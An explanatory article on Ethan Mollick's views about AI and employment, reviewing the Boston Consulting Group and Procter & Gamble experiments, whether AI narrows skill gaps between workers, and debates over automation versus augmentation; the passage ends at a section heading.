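# Ethan Mollick on AI, jobs and the gap between stronger and weaker workers

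## What does Mollick argue about AI and jobs?

Ethan Mollick is an associate professor of management at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, where he studies how artificial intelligence affects work, entrepreneurship and education. His faculty page, Wharton's *Ethan Mollick*, also lists him as co-director of the school's Generative AI Labs. His newsletter, One Useful Thing, reaches a much larger audience. In *Welcome to One Useful Thing*, Mollick explains that he writes every post himself and asks AI for feedback only once he has a complete draft. He has written two books on AI. *Co-Intelligence*, published in April 2024, dealt with chatbots. *Co-Existence* followed on 20 October 2026, and its publisher, Penguin Random House (2026), presents it as an argument that interaction with people, rather than their replacement, will define the future of AI.

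Mollick also produces some of the research he comments on and sometimes gets new models before the public does, so he is a close observer of AI but hardly a detached one. He co-authored *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, so when he tells readers that AI helps weaker workers most, he is partly reporting his own results. He had early access to Claude Fable, a model from the AI company Anthropic, for *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (2026).

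The dates of Mollick's opinions matter because the AI he writes about has changed. The AI he described in 2023 answered questions in a chat window, while the AI he described in late 2026 works alone for hours, and he no longer thinks some of his earlier views apply to it.

### Tasks and jobs

A task is a single piece of work with a result someone can check, such as drafting a letter or reading an X-ray. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. In 2023, Mollick gave the example of a doctor, who diagnoses patients, treats them, gives advice, fills out expense reports and oversees the office staff, and who is unlikely to be equally good at all five. The distinction matters because people worry about jobs, while experiments mostly measure tasks, and it takes further argument to draw conclusions about jobs from those results.

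Automation, augmentation and displacement are three more terms for what AI may do to work. If a bookkeeper spends ten hours a week matching invoices to payments, automation means that AI does the matching instead. Augmentation means that the bookkeeper still matches invoices but uses AI to get through twice as many, or to catch errors that used to slip past. Displacement affects employment itself, as when the firm cuts the bookkeeper's hours, lets the bookkeeper go, or hires nobody when a colleague retires. The last of these is easy to miss because no one loses a job they already had.

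Automation does not have to displace the bookkeeper, who may keep the salary and spend the ten hours on something better. Augmentation can displace workers if two bookkeepers with AI can do the work of three and the firm has no more work to give. Researchers also estimate AI exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. A high estimate is compatible with any of these outcomes, so it does not by itself predict job loss.

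Mollick does not always distinguish automation from displacement. In an interview with the news site Axios on 2 November 2026, published by Mills (2026) as *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, he used "pure automation" to mean firing the whole staff and replacing them with AI, which involves both.

### Leveler, escalator, kingmaker

In September 2023, Mollick wrote that AI "acts as a skills leveler for a huge range of professional work." This is his best-developed idea about AI and inequality between workers. It means that AI improves the performance of weaker workers more than that of stronger ones, so the gap between them shrinks. Mollick had in mind the consulting experiment and studies of writers, law students and customer service agents that had similar results.

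He then described two other patterns that might replace it. In the first, AI is an escalator. Everyone improves by about the same proportion, and after a period of adjustment the ranking is the same as before. In the second, AI is a kingmaker. A few people have a natural or learned gift for working with it and improve by orders of magnitude, while everyone else gains a little.

A hypothetical example with two workers shows how much these differ. Before AI, one produces 50 points' worth of work a week and the other produces 100. All the numbers in the table are made up.

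| Pattern | Weaker worker (50 before AI) | Stronger worker (100 before AI) | Stronger worker's output as a multiple of the weaker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveler | 90 | 105 | about 1.2 |
| Escalator | 70 | 140 | 2 |
| Kingmaker, if the weaker worker has the gift | 500 | 110 | about 0.2 |
| Kingmaker, if the stronger worker has the gift | 55 | 1,000 | about 18 |

In the escalator row, both workers gain 40%, so the stronger one still produces twice as much as the weaker one, but the difference between them grows from 50 points to 70. If the employer pays by output, the gap in their pay widens too. Whether AI "reduces inequality" can therefore depend on whether someone compares ratios or points, and two studies may seem to disagree because they use different measures.

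The kingmaker scenario takes up two rows in the table because Mollick did not say which workers would be best at using AI. If they are the people who were already best at the job, the gap between stronger and weaker workers would grow sharply. But skill with AI might be a separate talent, and then the ranking of workers could change completely. For example, a mediocre analyst who is very good at directing AI would overtake a superb analyst who is clumsy with it.

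Mollick was confident that leveling described the early results, but not that it would last. He gave two reasons why it might not. The AI of 2023 may have been too weak to help the best people, or they may have needed more training and practice before it helped them. In either case, leveling would be a temporary stage before the escalator. "We don't know the ultimate shape of the new post-AI skills distribution," he wrote.

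### From centaur to conjurer

The other half of Mollick's thinking is about how people and AI divide work. It starts from what he and his co-authors call the jagged frontier, the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly. This boundary does not follow how hard the tasks seem to people. On the website for *Co-Existence* (2026), Mollick puts winning a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad inside the frontier and reliably counting the objects in a picture outside it. Most jobs include tasks on both sides, so workers need a way to sort them.

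In 2023 and 2024, Mollick described two ways of working with AI. A centaur divides the work clearly, keeping some tasks and giving others to the AI. A cyborg works with the AI on a single task, passing parts of it back and forth. In *I, Cyborg* (2024), posted shortly before *Co-Intelligence* came out, he illustrated both with examples from writing that book. When reading technical papers, he worked as a centaur. He had the AI summarize a paper and compared the summary with his own reading, because he thought the AI was better at summarizing and he was better at understanding. When he got stuck on a paragraph, he worked as a cyborg and asked the AI for ten versions of it in four styles. He rarely used any of their text, but they helped him start writing again.

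Both methods have a person read each reply and choose the next step. Mollick thought this suited the AI of the time, which could take over chores. In March 2024 he told readers that they were very likely better than the best language model at whatever they did best. His own strength was writing, and he thought even skilled prompting could not get AI into the top 20% of human performance at it.

By September 2025 he was less sure that this picture would hold. In *On Working with Wizards* he still thought co-intelligence important, but he saw the technology moving "from collaboration to conjuring", with people becoming an audience rather than partners. The change came with agents, AI systems that carry out a task of many steps on their own once a person has given them a goal. In *Ethan Mollick*, a 2026 podcast from the software company Sana, he said that people had worked back and forth with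 chatbots on the assumption that AI made many mistakes and could take no action in the world. Error rates had since fallen, he said, though not to zero, and models could do several hours of work unaided.

Mollick posted *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence* on 4 June 2026 to announce the new book. The first book described a world where "humans were at the center" and chatbots helped, though he did not think it was exactly out of date. The first real coding agents had arrived in late 2025. Mollick cited Anthropic's report that AI now wrote 80% of its code and that each of its developers shipped eight times as much code. That is a rough measure, since eight times as much code need not mean eight times as much useful software. He expected many other fields to change as software had. He wrote that AI now outperformed people in some important areas of work, but he still believed people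 had a lot of room to thrive by using it.

In *Co-Existence*, Mollick adds a third figure, the conjurer, to the centaur and the cyborg. A conjurer summons agents, assigns them work and judges the results. Mollick added it because the older methods keep a person involved in each task, and one person can only follow so many tasks at once. He introduced the conjurer to his newsletter readers on the day the book came out, in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), and demonstrated the method with the post's charts. He gave an agent a couple of sentences of suggestions, and it set other agents to work on the research, graphs, layouts and citations. Within minutes it returned work that he thought would have taken him hours. It also caught that he had miscounted the months between his two books. Mollick mostly picked among the options and asked for better ones. He called this the most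 powerful way to use AI, but also a risky one, because the user loses control over how the AI gets its results.

Judging an AI's output is real work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick asked Anthropic's newest model to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first attempt was an accurate but dreary website for a fifteen-week course, with tests. The second was a children's game about ringing bells. Later the model wrote confident readings of the poems that took no account of what Auden had said about them. The AI made each repair in minutes, but Mollick had to point out every fault. This was one person's trial of one model, and Mollick admitted that he sometimes could not tell whether the weakness lay in its taste or in his instructions.

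Mollick thinks one version of conjuring is ultimately the wrong way to go. On the Sana podcast, he described StrongDM, a small security software company where no human may write code or even look at it. AI agents write the code, other agents attack it, and people only approve or refuse the finished product. Mollick wants people involved in the process, partly because he does not want one model's habits to shape every decision.

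In early 2024, Mollick saw the human contribution as whatever a person did better than AI. In *The Overhang* (September 2026), however, he called competing with AI on output "a losing game" and listed four advantages that people should bring to it instead: deep knowledge, wide knowledge, taste and agency. Deep knowledge lets an experienced accountant glance at a spreadsheet and know that something is off. Wide knowledge means having come across enough ideas to know what to ask for, because AI tends not to suggest them unprompted. Citing research from Anthropic, he also concluded that experts get both more work and better work out of AI.

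That last point partly conflicts with the leveler. If experts gain most, the gap between strong and weak workers grows, and the pattern looks more like an escalator or a kingmaker. The difference may lie in the work itself. The early studies mostly gave people a chatbot and a short task, and a chatbot can turn a poor draft into a decent one without much help. Directing an agent through a week's worth of work is harder, because the person has to know what is worth doing and spot what went wrong. Mollick allowed for such a change in 2023, but his emphasis in 2026 is clearly different.

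### His main claims, by date

- In September 2023 he held that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger performers in many kinds of professional work. He left the long-run pattern open.
- He also argued then that better performance on a few tasks need not cost anyone a job. A chief executive had predicted, to gasps from the audience, that within 18 months his company would need only 20% of its engineers. Mollick thought the prediction wrong.
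- In April 2024, in the part of *Co-Intelligence* that Fortune reprinted, Mollick (2024) compared AI to the spreadsheet, which ended the adding of figures by hand and moved clerks on to broader questions.
- On the 2026 podcast he said that this is a great time to be an expert, and that producing new experts is becoming a problem. Beginners learn by trying and failing at harder and harder tasks, and AI lets them skip that. He put the blame on people's choices more than on the technology.
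- In September 2026 he wrote that existing models were already enough to transform large sections of the economy, and that people were barely using what they could do.
- In October 2026 he maintained that even where AI is excellent, small gaps in its ability create a large need for people, "at least for now."
- On 2 November 2026 he told Mills that AI will have an effect on jobs and that policy should encourage augmentation over automation. Jobs "tend to evolve", in his view, which may feel exciting or catastrophic depending on the job.
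- A week later he judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. In most actual jobs, he added, using a computer is one task among many.

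## How good is the evidence that AI narrows skill gaps?

Mollick's claim that AI is a leveler relies most on the consulting experiment he helped run. That experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 improved consultants' work on many tasks. It is harder to tell whether GPT-4 also narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker consultants, because the best-known figures come from comparing people with their own earlier scores instead of with similar people who had no AI.

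### The consulting experiment

In spring 2023, 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) took part in the study, about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. BCG admits around 1% of applicants, so the "weaker" consultants were weak only compared with very able colleagues. Most were early in their careers. They had reason to try hard. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports that honest effort earned credit toward the annual bonus, the bottom 5% lost that credit, and supervisors heard about the top 20%. BCG collected the data and passed it to the academics, and three of the nine co-authors worked for the firm at the time.

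Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to three groups. The control group continued without AI. The second group got GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in the version available at the end of April 2023. The third got GPT-4 and videos and documents on how to write prompts. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* lists Mollick's contributions as the design, the prompt training and the framing. Two Harvard researchers, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and Karim Lakhani, led the analysis.

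About half of the consultants, 385 people, worked on product development. For the baseline, they had 30 minutes to come up with a new drink and plan its launch. For the main task, they had 90 minutes to answer 18 questions about a new shoe, which included listing ten ideas, writing a press release and outlining a magazine article. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could give useful answers to simple prompts on this material, so the task was inside the jagged frontier. MBA students graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

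The consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the questions than those without it, reached the last one about 25% sooner, and scored 32% higher on quality. The quality gain was 17% to 19% when GPT-4 did the grading and 36% to 39% when design students with experience in footwear did. All the graders found a clear improvement, and because the researchers chose at random who got AI, the improvement is hard to attribute to anything else.

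The other 373 consultants got a problem that the researchers had designed for GPT-4 to get wrong. They had to advise the chief executive of a clothing company on which of three brands to invest in. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants picked the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and the training. The training that Mollick worked on helped a little on the shoe task but may have done harm here, although the difference between the two AI groups is only weakly significant. The AI users also wrote more persuasively, even when they picked the wrong brand.

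In BCG's own account of the experiment, Candelon, Krayer and colleagues suspect that training made people overconfident. They put the average loss on this task at 23%, which is the same fall of 19 percentage points as a share of 84.5%. The loss was 17% among the consultants who had ranked highest on the baseline. This suggests that weaker consultants lost more and that AI widened the gap on this task. This single task was chosen because AI would fail at it, so the result doesn't show how often such tasks come up at work, but it does mean that leveling depends on the AI being right.

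### From 22% to 4%

In September 2023, Mollick wrote that consultants who scored in the lower half at baseline had improved by 43% with AI, while those in the upper half had improved by 17%. He said the gap between the two halves had shrunk from 22% to 4%.

The arithmetic roughly works. If the upper half starts with an average of 100, the lower half starts at 78. A 17% gain takes the upper half to 117, and a 43% gain takes the lower half to about 112. That leaves a gap of about 5 points, or between 4% and 5% of the upper half's score.

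The figures of 43% and 17% come from the working paper of September 2023. The final version, published in Organization Science in March 2026, gives smaller gains of 31% and 11%, according to Harvard Business School's summary, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). The most likely reason for the drop is a change in grading. Three people graded each answer for the journal version, instead of two, and the control group scored higher.

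| | Working paper, 2023 | Journal version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Graders per answer | 2 | 3 |
| Average score without AI | 4.10 | 4.38 |
| Quality gain with GPT-4 alone | 38% | 30% |
| Quality gain with GPT-4 and training | 43% | 34% |
| Lower half's gain over its own baseline | 43% | 31% |
| Upper half's gain over its own baseline | 17% | 11% |

If the halves again start at 100 and 78, the newer percentages raise them to 111 and 102. The gap still shrinks by more than half, but the remaining gap is about 8% instead of 4%. This is only an illustration, because the new grading may have changed the starting gap too.

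### Regression to the mean

Readers commenting on Mollick's 2023 post pointed out a problem with both pairs of percentages. A score on a half-hour test depends on both skill and luck. One consultant might happen to think of a good drink and land in the upper half, while another has a bad morning and lands in the lower half. Because such luck rarely repeats, the upper half will tend to fall back toward the average on the next test and the lower half to rise, with or without help. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

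Comparing people's scores with AI to their own earlier scores can be misleading. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all the consultants were equally skilled, and that the upper half scored 100 on the drink task and the lower half 78 purely by luck. Both halves would then score about 89 on the shoe task without AI. If AI raised everyone's score by 26 points, to 115, the lower half would have gained 47% over its earlier score and the upper half 15%. Those figures are very similar to the ones Mollick quoted, even though the consultants in this example had no skill gap for AI to narrow.

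The researchers could test whether AI narrowed the gap by splitting the control consultants into halves by their drink scores and comparing the halves on the shoe task. If the control group's gap stayed near 22% while the AI users' gap fell to 4%, AI narrowed it, but if both fell to 4%, the gap would have narrowed anyway. One of Mollick's readers proposed this check. Neither the working paper nor the main text of the journal version reports it, and the chart of the two halves covers only people who had AI.

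The published tables allow a rough estimate of how much the gap would have shrunk without AI. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* includes a regression that relates drink scores to shoe scores across all 385 consultants, after allowing for who had AI. Consultants who scored one point higher on the drink task scored only 0.17 points higher on the shoe task, on average. That figure is roughly the average for three equal-sized groups, two with AI and one without. Even if drink scores predicted nothing in the two AI groups, the figure for the control group could only be about 0.5, since 0.5, 0 and 0 average about 0.17. At 0.5, a gap of 22 points would have shrunk to about 11 without AI.

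The 2023 figures give even less support to the idea that AI narrows skill gaps. The gap among AI users fell from 22 points to about 5, so roughly a quarter of it carried over from one task to the next. In the 2023 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the average share carried over for all three groups was 0.16. If the AI users were above that average, the control group must have been below it, and its gap would have closed at least as much as theirs.

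These rough calculations assume that drink scores varied about equally in all three groups. The margin of error is also wide, since the true value behind the 0.17 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.29. The calculations make it likely that a good part of the fall from 22% to 4% would have happened anyway, but they don't prove that AI had no leveling effect.

If AI is a leveler, people who use it should end up with scores closer together than people who do not, which can be checked without baseline scores. In the journal version, they did not. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, was 0.45 in the control group, 0.61 with GPT-4 alone and 0.52 with GPT-4 and training. As a share of each group's average score, the spread hardly changed, at about 10%, 11% and 9%. Candelon and colleagues report that GPT-4 dramatically reduced the variance in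 performance, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. They may have compared AI users' scores with the same people's baseline scores.

AI may have made the old differences matter less and created new ones. The 2023 version has an appendix on how much of GPT-4's text people kept. The researchers matched each answer with the most similar text GPT-4 gave that consultant and measured how many characters had to change to turn one into the other. People most commonly kept about 87%, which amounts to changing a few words. Those who kept more got better grades. According to Candelon and colleagues, each 10% change from GPT-4's draft was associated with a drop of around 17 percentile points in the quality ranking.

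The best reason to believe that some leveling took place is that most people handed in GPT-4's text almost unchanged, so their own ability to write about shoes cannot have counted for much. In that case, the work they handed in became more equal, but nobody tested whether the weaker consultants had become any better at doing it themselves. The researchers also warn that some people who kept most of GPT-4's text may have pasted its first answer, while others may have pushed it through several drafts before accepting one. Guiding GPT-4 through those drafts would be a new skill, and differences in that skill could explain why the scores stayed so spread out.

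### Other studies that found leveling

Mollick cited four more studies in 2023, and the case for leveling is stronger with them than without them.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang of MIT gave writing tasks to college-educated professionals and let some of them use ChatGPT. Half of the performance gap between good and bad writers disappeared. Everyone did a first task without AI, and Noy and Zhang looked at how well scores on it predicted scores on the second, both for people who had ChatGPT and for people who did not. The consulting paper lacks this comparison, so their result is better evidence of leveling, at least for short pieces of professional writing.

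Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer service agents at a company that was introducing an AI assistant in stages. Agents in the bottom fifth caught up with higher performers, and the best agents gained little or nothing. Of the four studies, this is closest to ordinary employment because the agents were dealing with real customers. The assistant was from an older generation than GPT-4.

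Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser measured how creative a group of writers were, then gave some of them story ideas from GPT-4. With five ideas to choose from, the less creative writers scored about as well as the more creative ones. Jonathan Choi and Daniel Schwarcz had law students answer exam questions with GPT-4. Students near the bottom of the class caught up with those at the top, whose results fell slightly. The law students' results need some care, because regression to the mean would also raise low scores and lower high ones.

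Different teams ran these studies on different kinds of people, so luck on the first test is unlikely to explain all of the results. But in all of the studies the tasks were short and the AI was good at them, and in the experiments someone else had already decided what needed doing.

### When stronger workers gain more

Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small entrepreneurs in Kenya access to business advice from AI. On average, it made no difference to how their businesses did, but entrepreneurs who were already doing well did better with the advice, and those who were doing badly did worse.

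The consulting paper discusses this result and concludes that AI's effect depends on the task and the setting. One plausible explanation is that a consultant could hand in GPT-4's press release unchanged, while an entrepreneur has to choose the advice that suits the business and then carry it out. Both steps take judgment that struggling entrepreneurs may lack. Much professional work is probably closer to the Kenyan case than to the shoe task.

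Experiments also give AI to people who might never have used it otherwise. In the consulting study, 97.6% of those who had access used it at least once. Elsewhere people choose for themselves, and *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* cites evidence that early adopters are more often men and people who are confident with technology. One of the studies it cites, by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, is titled *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*. Unequal adoption can outweigh AI's leveling effect. If Mollick's figures are right, AI lifts a weaker consultant from 78 to 112 and a stronger one from 100 to 117. If only the stronger one uses it, the gap between them grows from 22 points to 39.

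### Evidence from before agents

Mollick has since pointed to a limit of this research, writing in a social media post that researchers had been starting to get a picture of how chatbots affect work, but that there was "no real data on agents." He described a "genuine discontinuity in AI ability" that came with practical agents in 2026. The post is quoted in an AI-written article on the news site gentic.news, dated 16 April 2026.

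Mollick was talking about research on AI and work in general, but his point also applies to his own claim that AI narrows skill gaps. The studies he relied on in 2023 tested chatbots and older assistants. They are still evidence of what those tools did, but they give little reason to expect the same effect from AI agents.

Agents could narrow or widen the gap between stronger and weaker workers. An agent that completes a whole project makes a worker's own drafting ability matter even less than it did when consultants pasted in GPT-4's answers, which would narrow the gap. But someone still has to notice when the agent has relied on the spreadsheet and missed what was in the interviews. In the consulting experiment, the people with the best baseline scores seem to have been somewhat better at catching this kind of mistake, though even they did worse with AI than without it.

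## Does he expect AI to replace workers or to help them?

When an interviewer on the Sana podcast asked in 2026 whether white-collar jobs would still exist in two years, Mollick answered, "Obviously." He expects AI to take over many tasks and people's jobs to shift toward whatever it still does badly. That is a good reason to think firms will still need people, but a much weaker basis for predicting how many they will need.

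### Why he thinks jobs will survive

A chief executive with a few hundred engineers had been experimenting with GPT-4 and expected to need only 20% of them. The executive thought the remaining engineers could come straight from high school, and expected the same in sales and marketing. Mollick replied on One Useful Thing in September 2023 that many of the tasks in a job still need human judgment, and that AI's abilities are uneven, so it is unlikely to do all of them well. The worker therefore keeps some tasks and spends the time saved on more valuable work.

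The last step assumes that employers will let workers spend the saved time on something better, which they might not do even if AI can't do a whole job. Mollick knew this was unsettled, and in the same post he asked whether firms would be tempted to cut wages or headcount.

By 2026 he had developed his view further. On the Sana podcast he described the O-ring model of jobs, in which some tasks are so important that doing them badly ruins everything else. The model is named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost even though thousands of other parts worked.

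A made-up example shows how this could protect workers. Suppose a job has ten tasks, each with a quality between 0 and 1, and the job's value is the ten qualities multiplied together. AI scores 0.9 on nine tasks but 0.5 on the tenth, where a person scores 0.95. Putting the person on the tenth task raises the job's value from 0.19 to 0.37. If AI then improves to 0.99 on the other nine, the person raises the value from 0.46 to 0.87, adding more than twice as much as before.

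This is one way to understand Mollick's October 2026 claim that small gaps in AI's ability create large needs for people, "at least for now." The example also shows why he needs that qualification, since the person adds nothing once AI reaches 0.95 on the tenth task.

Mollick expects the gap to move. In software, he said, the scarce skill used to be writing clean code, and now it is closer to managing engineers, which means deciding where a product should go, what to test and whether the result is good enough. He admitted that AI might do that next, but expected another bottleneck to appear if it did. He also pointed out that AI is expensive to run, so people will sometimes be cheaper. His own charts seem to weaken this cost argument. By his figures, the cost of a correct answer on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen from 30 cents to 0.04 cents, although an agent working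 for hours uses far more computing than one answer does.

### How many people a firm needs

Even if the gaps never close, a firm may need fewer people. If AI takes over 80% of the work of each of 100 engineers, every engineer still has tasks that AI can't do, as Mollick argued. But those tasks add up to only 20 full-time jobs, as the chief executive predicted. To keep all 100 engineers busy, the firm would have to find about five times as much work.

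Mollick thinks good firms will look for that extra work. In May 2023, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, he argued that companies that use their newly productive staff to do more should dominate those that produce the same amount with fewer people. He added that workers who feel safe will share what they learn about AI, while frightened ones will hide it. Both reasons are plausible, but the first depends on customers wanting more of what the firm makes. A game company might sell five times as many games, but a payroll department can't process five times as many paychecks unless the company has five times as many employees.

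### How fast the gaps are closing

The Remote Labor Index is a direct test of how much paid work AI can do alone. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how AI agents attempt real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

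When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, and in November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. An argument that relies on gaps in AI's ability is clearly somewhat weaker than it was when the index came out.

A freelance project is closer to a task than to a job, though, because the client has already decided what to make. A client who orders 100 projects and gets 41 good ones also has to find out which 41 are good, so checking is a large part of the work at that success rate. If the rate reached 99%, many clients would probably stop checking.

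In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, which were much more like an employee's. No model met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The models tended to stick with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that they are not ready to take over the checking.

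Epoch is one small organization with demanding research work, so its results may not apply to an insurance office. But they fit Mollick's view that a model can be very good at well-defined work and still not be able to do a whole job well. Neither test measures how many employees a firm would keep to do what the model can't.

### One person with AI against a team of two

Mollick helped design the experiment that bears most directly on staffing. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) studied 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, between May and July 2024. Each spent a day in an online workshop developing an idea for their own business unit, such as a new product or package. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, with or without AI. Every pair had one person from research and development and one from the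 commercial side. The AI was GPT-4, or GPT-4o in the July sessions, and everyone who got it also had an hour of training. Expert evaluators graded the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

| Who did the work | Proposals | Quality gain over one person without AI, in standard deviations | Share of proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | – | 5.8% |
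| Two people without AI | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. A firm that wants better products could keep both people and give them AI. A firm that wants the same products for less could give AI to one of them and do without the other, since a proposal of the same quality now takes one person's day of work instead of two people's. The paper acknowledges that some firms may focus on efficiency and others on how people and AI complement each other. Procter & Gamble itself wanted the best possible ideas.

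The best reason to keep the second person is that pairs with AI produced top proposals about twice as often as individuals with AI (last column). But that difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the difference between pairs with AI and pairs without it could easily be chance. Adding a second person to someone who already had AI barely changed average quality.

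The researchers also roughly estimated how much of the benefit came from AI doing what a colleague would have done. AI improved individuals' work by 0.37 standard deviations but pairs' work by only about 0.15. They infer that about 40% of an individual's gain came from help that is also useful to pairs, and the other 60% from AI substituting for a teammate. They call this split indicative rather than causal, partly because individuals and pairs use AI differently.

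People were still better at judging ideas. Everyone came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for AI users. The AI users did better anyway because they had better ideas to choose from.

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, his 2025 One Useful Thing post about the experiment, Mollick concluded that AI augments people, "at least with the current set of AI tools." On the Sana podcast a year later, he called those tools obsolete and talked about "role collapse" instead. He said some companies now combine the product manager and the coder into a single "builder." He did not say whether those companies keep as many people as before, so it is unclear from his account whether the change displaces anyone.

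The experiment can't settle that either. It lasted a day, most of the pairs were strangers, and nobody's job depended on the result. The company had also given money to the Harvard institute involved, and one of the lead researchers had worked for the company as a consultant. The researchers state that they kept full independence.

Mollick has also become less certain about how AI will affect middle managers. In 2024 he told Charter, a publication about the workplace, that AI was partly about "empowering middle managers, not necessarily replacing them." By 2026 he was asking whether a chief executive could manage more people directly once AI did much of the middle managers' work.

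### Who trains the next experts?

If the remaining workers' job is to judge AI's work, they have to learn how to do it. In December 2024, in another remark that Willison quotes, Mollick said that AI is often most useful to people who are already expert enough to spot its mistakes. He thought it was least helpful in the deep work that made them experts.

On the Sana podcast, Mollick argued that the usual way of training people has broken down. Junior employees used to do the work their managers didn't want to do. The manager got cheap help that was easy to check, and the junior learned the job and its unwritten rules, even from a bad manager, without anyone having to plan the teaching. According to him, this arrangement ended in a single summer. Managers now prefer to give the work to AI, which is faster and doesn't complain, and juniors who do get the work are better off handing it to AI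 themselves.

In the first case, the firm may stop hiring juniors, which is one possible explanation for falling employment among young workers. In the second, the junior has a job but may learn little from it.

Mollick and his co-authors have some evidence on the second case. They gave 244 junior associates and consultants at BCG a problem like the one GPT-4 got wrong in the consulting experiment and let them use GPT-4 however they liked. Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI*, an article from MIT's business school, that about 60% worked as cyborgs and only 14% as centaurs, who did the analysis themselves and asked for specific help, such as the formula for a growth rate. Another 27% were what the researchers call self-automators, who handed over nearly the whole task. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that 44% of the self-automators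 did not change the AI's answer at all.

The centaurs gave the most accurate recommendations and also learned more about the business problem. The cyborgs mainly became better at working with AI, and the self-automators improved at neither. So only about one in seven of these ambitious young consultants used AI in a way that built the expertise they would later need to check its work. However, the consultants chose their own methods, so the centaurs may have been more knowledgeable or more careful to begin with. What they learned from one assignment is also weak evidence of how their skills would develop over a career.

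Mollick wants employers to deliberately teach juniors what they used to pick up by accident. He suggests having them defend their work against hard questions, giving them professional exams, or setting aside time for them to work without AI and judging the results. These are sensible ideas, but they cost money now and the benefits come years later, possibly to a competitor that hires the trained worker away. Each firm would rather let another do the training, and Mollick says that companies are not built to tolerate a learning process.

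### Is the outcome a choice?

Mollick responds to most of these worries by saying that people can decide how to use AI. In November 2026, Mills asked him whether that was realistic when chief executives are under pressure to deliver profits. He said that most chief executives he talks to know that "pure automation" is not what they want. He argued that firing everyone and replacing them with AI does not build a competitive advantage.

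He talks to many executives, but his impression of them is weaker evidence than a survey, and they have reason to sound humane in front of a well-known professor. More importantly, a firm can reject pure automation and still cut a third of its staff. Mollick called for policy that encourages augmentation, but in that interview he did not say what the policy should be.

The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson are more specific in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, published in February 2026. They define pro-worker technologies as ones that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, they write that an automated system has to be nearly flawless to be useful, because nobody would put up with a spreadsheet that made up numbers. A tool for an expert can be much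 less reliable, just as a stethoscope helps a doctor without making the diagnosis. This is close to Mollick's argument about gaps and has the same weakness, since it matters less as AI makes fewer mistakes.

Their definition is also stricter than that of augmentation. At Procter & Gamble, AI helped technical specialists come up with more commercial ideas. This expanded what the specialists could do, but it may also have made their commercial colleagues' expertise less valuable. A tool that augments one worker can harm another, so encouraging augmentation would not necessarily protect jobs.

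Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson worry that economic incentives and business habits push firms toward replacing people, and they want government to counter that pressure. Government already has a lot of influence over the technology that hospitals and schools use. After a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties to promote electronic health records, the share of American hospitals using them rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. They also point out that the US tax code favors spending on machinery over spending on training workers, and suggest treating the two equally.

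Competition is the main reason to doubt that executives can make this choice on their own. Suppose AI doubles what each worker can produce, and two rival firms have 100 workers each. One keeps everyone and doubles its output, while the other keeps 50 people and cuts its prices. If customers want twice as much, the first firm can win, as Mollick predicted in 2023. If they don't, it is paying 50 people to make things it can't sell, and it may soon lay them off even if it meant to keep them.

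Mollick recognizes this problem in individual workers. On the Sana podcast he said that a junior employee would be foolish to struggle through a task alone while colleagues secretly used AI, so employers have to change the incentives. The same reasoning applies to a firm whose rivals are cutting staff. A tax change would at least reach all of a country's firms at once, so a company that trained its workers would not be the only one paying for training.

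## How large and how fast will the effects be, and who disagrees?

Mollick expects AI's abilities to keep growing exponentially while organizations change much more slowly. He thinks AI will have a large effect on work, but that nobody can forecast what it will do to jobs. Most economists who have studied the data agree that AI has not caused mass job loss so far. They disagree about how soon that could change, and about whether AI explains the poor job market for young workers.

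### Fast models, slow organizations

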